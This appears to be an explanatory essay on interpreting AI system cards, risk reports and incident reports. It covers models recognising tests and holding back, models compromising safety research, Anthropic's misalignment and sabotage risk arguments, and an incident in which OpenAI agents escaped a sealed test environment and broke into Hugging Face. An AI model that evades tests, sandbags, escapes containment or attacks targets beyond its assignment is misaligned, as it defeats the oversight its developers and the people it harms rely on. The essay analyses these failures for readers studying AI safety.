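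One remedy is to base tests on customers' work, which is probably closer to real use than invented tasks are. According to Finance.ua, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool, in which Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, customers tend to give a stronger model longer jobs and more access than they gave the last one. The sample is also modest for measuring rare failures. Even if a model had no failures in 54,000 tasks, its failure rate could still be one in 18,000, or about 56 failures a day at a million tasks a day.

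The calculation also assumes that testers notice each failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. At the launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it gets harder to understand exactly what models can do as they become more capable, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

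### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can lead a model to behave more safely in tests than in ordinary use, like a driver who slows down only near speed cameras.

In 2025, Anthropic documented in detail how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the company's alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes. In about 13% of cases, the model openly challenged the evaluators or refused to answer, much more often than earlier models had.

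Since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also examined Sonnet 4.5's internal workings. The model's representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Researchers then suppressed these representations with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Sonnet 4.5 became much less likely to mention that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic said it could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

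When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of the improvement. Anthropic suspects that a model that notices a test pays more attention to its ethical principles, and it found no sign of intent to deceive the evaluators. But the reason a model behaves better during a test makes little difference to someone estimating its failure rate.

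If a model can recognise tests, the rule of three's upper bound on its failure rate can rise substantially. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 trials, and that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. Testers can then learn about ordinary use only from the trials it did not recognise. If it recognised 13%, 870 useful trials remain and the bound rises only from 0.3% to 0.34%. If it recognised 90%, only 100 remain and the bound rises to 3%. Testers seldom know how many trials the model recognised, because counting its remarks about being tested gives only a minimum.

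Steering a model's internal activations is not a reliable way to find out whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses an experiment in which steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might take part in harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than it did in tests. Anthropic also offered a harmless explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real customers. Zvi thinks it should not be so difficult to test which explanation is right.

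OpenAI reported an increase in evaluation awareness for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the level was already high. Zvi describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware, sometimes without saying so, and expects that without a change of course future versions will always know when they are being tested. He is extrapolating from a few models, but Anthropic is also uneasy. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

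A model can also distort a capability test if it recognises the test and holds back. Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in OpenAI's biology tests, in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for AISI. Holding back can only lower a score, so as models get better at recognising tests, a low score on a dangerous task becomes harder to trust, while a high score remains as informative as before.

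### Tests with the safeguards off

Anthropic ran some agent tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with harmless and dual-use security work most often.

Tests run on a model without the product's filters are most informative about what the model would do for an attacker who has got past those filters, or for the developer's own staff if they use an unfiltered copy.

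AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and every target simulated. Some of the attacks were supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack against targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

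This reverses the order in OpenAI's own test, where Sol left its authorised target almost half the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, since the tasks were different. "Astra stays within its limits" is an absence claim, and a reader who inferred it from the 0% in OpenAI's test would have been wrong about the other kind of task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the outside findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI did describe them in the system card, including the fake identities that Astra created.

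The configuration tested can also make a model look more capable than the version most customers get. OpenAI notes that the Astra results in *Path to Astra* come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration. Daybreak is a programme that gives cybersecurity defenders wider access, while the public version refuses to write working attacks. An ordinary customer would therefore not get the performance that earned Astra 100% on ExploitBench.

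### Changes after the tests

Test results describe the version of the model and safeguards that was tested. If a developer changes either one, the new version starts with no trials. The old results may still be a good guide if the change is small, but someone has to judge whether it is.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and updated the GPT-5.6 models in August. It assessed the updated models, found that neither reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and kept the safeguards from the original card. It also added its first tests against safety standards specific to teenagers. After the update, the July card still described the safeguards correctly, but its test results were for the older models.

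Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 after replacing the safeguard against using the model to develop advanced language models. Such requests now fall back to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, because it was no longer relevant. An outsider who had tested Fable 5 on this kind of work before the change would need to repeat the tests.

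Developers sometimes announce a change in advance. According to the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic is temporarily using a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block. Results from tests with the wider margin may not apply once Anthropic narrows it.

### Tests that models have outgrown

When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test is saturated and no longer shows how capable the model is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, so Astra is better, but a more capable successor would also score 100%. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%, so the test can still measure improvement in later models.

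Saturation is a bigger problem for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can support such a claim by showing that the model fails at easier parts of the work, but once the model passes all of those tests, that argument no longer works. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that the company is going on "vibes". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites its own experience that the model remains far from substituting for its research staff, along with internal measures showing that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. This evidence is relevant, and arguably closer to the real question than a short test would be, but outsiders can't reproduce it, and basing a risk rating on it takes further argument.

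New tests take time to build and can be small. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench contained 20 flaws, so each accounts for five percentage points of the score. If a weaker model failed on all 20, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be about 14%.

### Which results outsiders can repeat

A reader who doubts a result can try to repeat the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how far this is possible for that card. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared Anthropic's card with four of the company's earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

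CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, on large computing budgets, or on configurations not available through its public API. Outsiders with enough money could pay for the computing, but only Anthropic can release its methods or make the configurations available. When Simula published its summary, outsiders could not run either model, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export control directive.

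The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic gives more information than either about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. They noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and they objected to a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. With such a safeguard, outsiders who get a lower score than Anthropic did can't easily tell whether the published score is wrong or the safeguard lowered their own.

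CAISS's other main criticism is that Anthropic gave little emphasis to regressions, reporting them under a reassuring headline. One example is AISI's finding, included in the card, that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it works against attempts to test and evaluate it. A sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% differs from a rise from 10% to 70%. CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

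The CAISS summary and the system card seem to conflict on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into a model's input. CAISS writes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking these attacks. Anthropic describes the model's resistance as broadly comparable to that of earlier models, and reports the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Both claims may be right, because a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another. A customer worried about prompt injection should compare the individual tests and ignore both summaries.

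*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 while it was on sale, because the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%. These safeguards protect the public, but they also prevent outsiders from fully checking what the underlying model can do.

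Across the industry, tests are rarely repeated by a second party. In the database that Reuel and colleagues built for *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up may explain many of these gaps, but it is hard to know because so many settings are missing from the record.

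OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models that summer. Someone other than the developer therefore ran the tests, although the public still cannot repeat them and a competitor's independence raises questions too.

### What imperfect tests are good for

A test can reveal a hazard without a representative sample or a million trials. In OpenAI's testing, Astra found two flaws in V8, which OpenAI is disclosing to the people who maintain the software. AISI's supply-chain simulation showed that the model sometimes attacks targets nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI can train against this behavior and monitor for it, even without knowing how often it would occur with the classifiers on.

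Tests can also be used to compare versions of a model. A test that is harder than real use is harder for both the old model and the new one, so the difference between their scores can be informative even when neither score is a good estimate of what customers will see. The comparison is unreliable if a flaw in the test affects the versions unequally. GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often than its predecessor did, which may account for part of any improvement in its test behaviour.

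Small differences between models' results can be due to chance. In Anthropic's test of forbidden requests, Haiku 5.5's refusal rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's. Even if all 610 runs for each model were independent, chance could produce a gap of about four points in either direction, so the test doesn't establish that Haiku 5.5 refuses more often. Comparing the models request by request might give a clearer answer. Anthropic sometimes takes chance into account, as when it describes Opus 5.5's results on election integrity as slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error.

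A precise result is also useful to others because it can be shown to be wrong. OpenAI's 0% was specific enough for AISI's findings to show where it stopped applying. The Fable 5 card described a change to how Anthropic marked a benchmark called BenchCAD. Anthropic later corrected the description because the published scores came from runs made before the change. If the card had given only the scores, anyone trying to repeat the test would have had to guess how Anthropic marked it.

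## How developers argue from test results to a low risk

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. For its system card, teams used the model to work through two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. In the results, which Zvi quotes, graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overstated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

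Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, the threshold in its safety policy for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This conclusion required a judgment that results of 15 days and 3 out of 10 fall short of the threshold. Zvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed it.

A test result below the threshold is not enough to show that the risk is low, because a threshold describes only what a model can do. The risk also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm, and whether the safeguards stop them. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model above the threshold might carry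 less risk than Mythos 5 if only a few vetted laboratories could use it.

### Who sets the thresholds and who applies them

Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and that the first trial of one began that September. There were twelve such policies by the time the paper was published.

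Most of the thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. For example, a model reaches the higher of Anthropic's cybersecurity levels only if it can conduct operations "completely and autonomously", develop new kinds of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 can't do this, although according to Zvi it has nearly saturated ExploitBench. A numerical threshold would be easier to check, but it would tie the policy to a test that may become too easy for models within months.

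The RSP's upper threshold for AI research is met if a model becomes able to replace Anthropic's technical staff or if the pace of progress doubles. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the August 2026 risk report, quotes the second condition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time the threshold is met, and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

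Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. At OpenAI, the decision may go to the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the foundation's board, which involves more people besides the researchers but keeps the decision within the organisation. Both companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report, so "below the threshold" may not mean quite the same thing in August as it did in February. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

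OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, for the risk that they evade human oversight. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI has promised about an unreleased model needs to check which framework a promise comes from.

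Zvi extends his complaint about "vibes" to Anthropic's threshold decisions in general, though he says most of them are good. Experienced staff can weigh evidence that no formula would handle well, such as a biologist's opinion that a plan would fail in the laboratory. But new models arrive every few weeks, and each is only a little better than the last. If Anthropic compares each one mainly with its predecessor, it may never see a single result that seems to justify changing the rating.

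### The argument that misalignment risk is low

A developer is supposed to make its whole argument in a risk report. Anthropic's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run that covered the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic followed with a full report in February 2026, where it called this threat sabotage.

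Anthropic's August report, published with redactions, assesses the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings". According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low in February to low after several incidents. The assessment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2.

The argument has eight numbered claims. They make more sense once misalignment is divided into three kinds. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's conduct in a wide range of situations without anyone having noticed. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances. The total risk is then roughly a sum over the three kinds:

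risk ≈ Σ P(misalignment exists) × P(it leads to a serious attempt at harm) × P(the precautions fail)

A risk can be low if just one of these factors is low. For known misalignment, the first factor is 1 because Anthropic has seen it happen, so the other two have to be small.

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do something harmful without being noticed. This claim supports much of the rest of the argument, because a model that can't hide its actions will probably be caught in testing or soon afterwards. Evidence that an ability is limited has to come largely from tasks that models fail, and a model that recognises the test may be failing on purpose. Anthropic admits that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. It reports in the Mythos 5.2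 card that covert capabilities have increased, but not by enough, in its view, to overturn the claim.

Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, draws on behaviour that Anthropic has observed. This is better evidence than a forecast, but new observations can quickly change the assessment. Anthropic attributes its current rating to increased uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

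The most elaborate of the eight is Claim 3, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four grounds for it:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that people designed to produce misaligned models suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely". In February Anthropic had made a related point, that researchers find it difficult to produce models with coherent or subtle misalignment even on purpose.
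- The particular training that the covered models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment, which includes the behavioural tests in the system cards, makes it unlikely.

None of the four grounds is enough alone to justify "very unlikely". Together they can be, if they are independent pieces of evidence, but they overlap. If earlier models also had hidden faults and recognised their tests, the first ground would share the weakness of the fourth. Anthropic's admitted limitation on evaluation awareness applies here, and Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that the company regards its present methods of measuring that awareness as imperfect. She also reports that, according to Anthropic, a misaligned model might do badly in a test on purpose to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

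Claim 4 is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm. Anthropic argues for this in about two pages, compared with twelve for Claim 3. Limiting the claim to expected harm is prudent, since nobody can test every context. But Anthropic also admits that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects, which comes close to denying the claim.

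Claims 5 and 6 are about whether precautions would prevent a catastrophe if the earlier claims are wrong. Anthropic considers it likely that they would for known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment. It separates reversible from irreversible harms, and harm from its own use of the models from harm through customers. One threat is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse than it could across many research tasks. According to Kumari, Anthropic concedes that its models may understand how it oversees them better than its researchers think. That would weaken its confidence that the models can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

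Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. An error in this claim would be a particular problem, because the other claims cover only the threats that Anthropic thought of. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The largest difficulty is combining the claims. If three things must all go wrong before a disaster, and each independently has a 10% chance, the chance of a disaster is 0.1%. But if there is also a 2% chance that one hidden fact makes all three go wrong together, the total rises to about 2.1%, some twenty times higher. Strong covert capability could be such a fact, since a model that is good at concealment might both pass the alignment assessment and evade the monitoring. This is a good reason to scrutinize Claim 1 more closely than its place in a list of eight would suggest.

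In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but not whether the description is accurate. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review might catch errors of reasoning, but it would do little to reassure anyone who suspects that Claude is misaligned.

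For each new model, Anthropic explains only what has changed since the last full argument. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it accepts that the model's greater abilities weaken Claim 1 and parts of Claims 3 and 4, and leaves the other five claims as they were. It says its conclusions still hold because they had more support than they needed. Zvi accepts this for now but worries that a company can keep dismissing small changes until the original argument no longer holds.

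### Safety cases and the burden of proof

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to safety-critical industries. For example, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to a regulator. An operator may not run a platform unless the regulator accepts its safety case.

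A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model is safe enough for our engineers to use on our own code", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. A safety case for an AI model might include many of the test results in its system card. If a developer leaves a hazard out of the system card, the card is still an accurate report of the tests it covers. The same omission makes a safety case's argument incomplete, so the developer has to address the hazard or narrow the claim.

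The burden of proof is also different, because a critic of a safety case needs only to show that the argument fails, even if the system is in fact safe, whereas a critic of a system card has to find evidence of danger. METR (2026) criticized the argument in a similar way when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Its review, published in May, said that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*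 limits these findings to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and the findings do not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

The August argument about misalignment is structured much like a safety case, with claims, subclaims and stated limitations. But it concludes only that the risk is "low", and doesn't have to show that this risk is acceptable for a stated use. No regulator has to accept the argument before Anthropic can release the next model.

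A safety case can also be done badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and had missed serious design flaws. An AI developer that wants to release its model is also tempted to assume that the model is safe.

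### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic

In November, METR and Anthropic openly disagreed about the speed-up METR had warned about in May. Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company and put the pace of progress at about twice the earlier rate. The Mythos 5.2 card, published a few days later and quoted by Zvi, gives Anthropic's view that internal use of the model has not doubled the company's overall pace of AI research.

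These statements concern different models, which is why they seem to contradict each other. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent internal models from METR's report. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR tested an early version of Model 3 for the card, but that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate of the speed-up comes from a trend across many of Anthropic's models, including Model 4, and describes the company's progress as of October rather than any single model.

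Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings on Anthropic's models. METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It found that the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Both figures measure how fast the models are improving, whatever the cause.

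Other numbers in the debate measure different things, such as researchers' output. In a July post, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

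| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 |
| More than 2 times | One researcher's total effective output, by Kwa's estimate |
| About 12 times | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model |
| 1.9 times | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate |
| 2 times | The RSP's threshold for the pace of progress |

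A large gain in productivity can produce a much smaller gain in progress. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI can speed up and half to waiting for experiments to run on a fixed supply of chips. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its original time, so it finishes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the project would finish only twice as fast.

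Anthropic used an argument of this general type in April. It estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than it had observed, which would be about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes this estimate and expresses strong doubt about it, predicting that a fortyfold acceleration of staff's work would produce much more than a doubling. By the autumn, staff were reporting a gain of about twelvefold, and METR was reporting progress at nearly double the old rate, mostly because of AI. If both reports are roughly right, Anthropic's April estimate was much too high. However, METR cautions that such self-reports are hard to interpret.

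#### The case that the threshold is not met

Anthropic's statement covers only acceleration caused by AI. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, and Rodriguez gives its best guess as about 80%. If progress is twice as fast, Anthropic gains one extra year of progress per year, of which AI accounts for 0.8 years. AI would then have made research 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top.

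The released model is also weaker at AI research than the version METR tested, and METR thought it unlikely that even that version could fully automate the work at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He emphasised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

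#### The case that it is

*AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes wording that sets the threshold at double the "pre-AI-assisted" rates. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using AI. If AI had made research 10% faster during that period, 1.9 times the baseline would be about 2.1 times the rate without AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read both her colleagues' report and the RSP, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

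Zvi agrees with her, mainly because of the uncertainty. In discussing the card, he cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more, so he argues that nobody can confidently say "less than 2". He also points out that the estimates keep rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 with the newest internal models. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic withdrew its earlier, more reassuring explanation that the recent gains were a one-time jump, and now finds that a lasting change of slope fits the scores better.

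The central estimate of the speed-up is 1.88, but the interval reaches 2.28, so the true value could be on either side of 2. The conclusion therefore depends on whether Anthropic must show that the speed-up is below 2 or its critics must show that it is above 2. A safety case would require Anthropic to show that it is below 2. The RSP goes partway towards this, because its threshold applies when Anthropic either observes the specified acceleration or expects it.

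The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. The statement appeared in an update to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. A close reading shows that the filing is consistent with the card. But someone who read only the card's statement about Mythos 5.2 could easily conclude that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, when for the purposes of its own policy it had.

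Zvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold. His evidence is that the earlier version was better at AI research, but that difference could have other explanations.

Outsiders can't determine how much of the speed-up AI has caused. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and for the public version the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. McCandlish says the redacted material is commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but he accepts that redacting it makes METR's work harder to check. On 5 November he said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against the RSP.

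## Incident reports and security records

A developer's argument that its models pose little risk depends partly on how they have behaved so far. Models have sometimes behaved badly, and the developer or the victim may then publish an incident report. The report is based on security records, which developers collect continuously, mostly without knowing which ones will matter.

The most basic record is the log, an automatic list of what a computer did and when. For an AI agent, it includes a transcript of the agent's actions and often its chain of thought. Monitoring programs scan the logs and raise alerts, and staff note what they did about each alert. Someone who finds a flaw in software describes it in a vulnerability report, usually addressed to the company that can fix it. In a retrospective review, a developer searches old test runs for problems that nobody noticed at the time. Investigators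 use all of these records to work out what happened and why.

Outsiders see little of this material. Developers usually keep raw logs private because the logs can contain passwords, customers' data and trade secrets. Some reports go only to the authorities, such as the police or, where a law requires it, a government office. Others are published with redactions. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, it gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

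Unlike a system card, which describes a model and comes out when the developer chooses, an incident report describes a past event. Often a victim of the event has its own logs and can contradict the developer's report or publish first, whereas people outside the company may never learn that a developer misreported a test in a system card.

### Who disclosed what about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, after finding an intruder in part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but did not know which model the agents used. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and similar keys), and was still checking whether the intruder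 had reached customers' data.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Some agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and then broke into Hugging Face.

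OpenAI disclosed further details in stages. In its first post, it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a model being prepared for release to customers. A week later, OpenAI added that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 29 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI presented its own timeline at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August and published its full technical report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, finds this report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which is a few pages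 shorter but includes code and evidence from the company's systems. She also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

The technical report makes the damage clearer. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A victim's early account can also be incomplete. Hugging Face's first disclosure did not mention any stolen code, though the company had warned that its assessment was unfinished.

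OpenAI's report also contains a good deal about the company's own mistakes. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had started leaving notes for one another in shared software.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
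| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that someone has gained administrator access to the shared software, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
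| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. After the second alert, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the agents soon found another flaw.

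Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In its 21 July post, it had written only that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but the post gave no indication that there had been two earlier ones. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights another detail from the Black Hat talk, that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

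OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be right, but OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this attack, so a kind of attack it has not seen would be a fairer test. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since the staff who received the one on 27 June let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

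### What METR found in the transcripts

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

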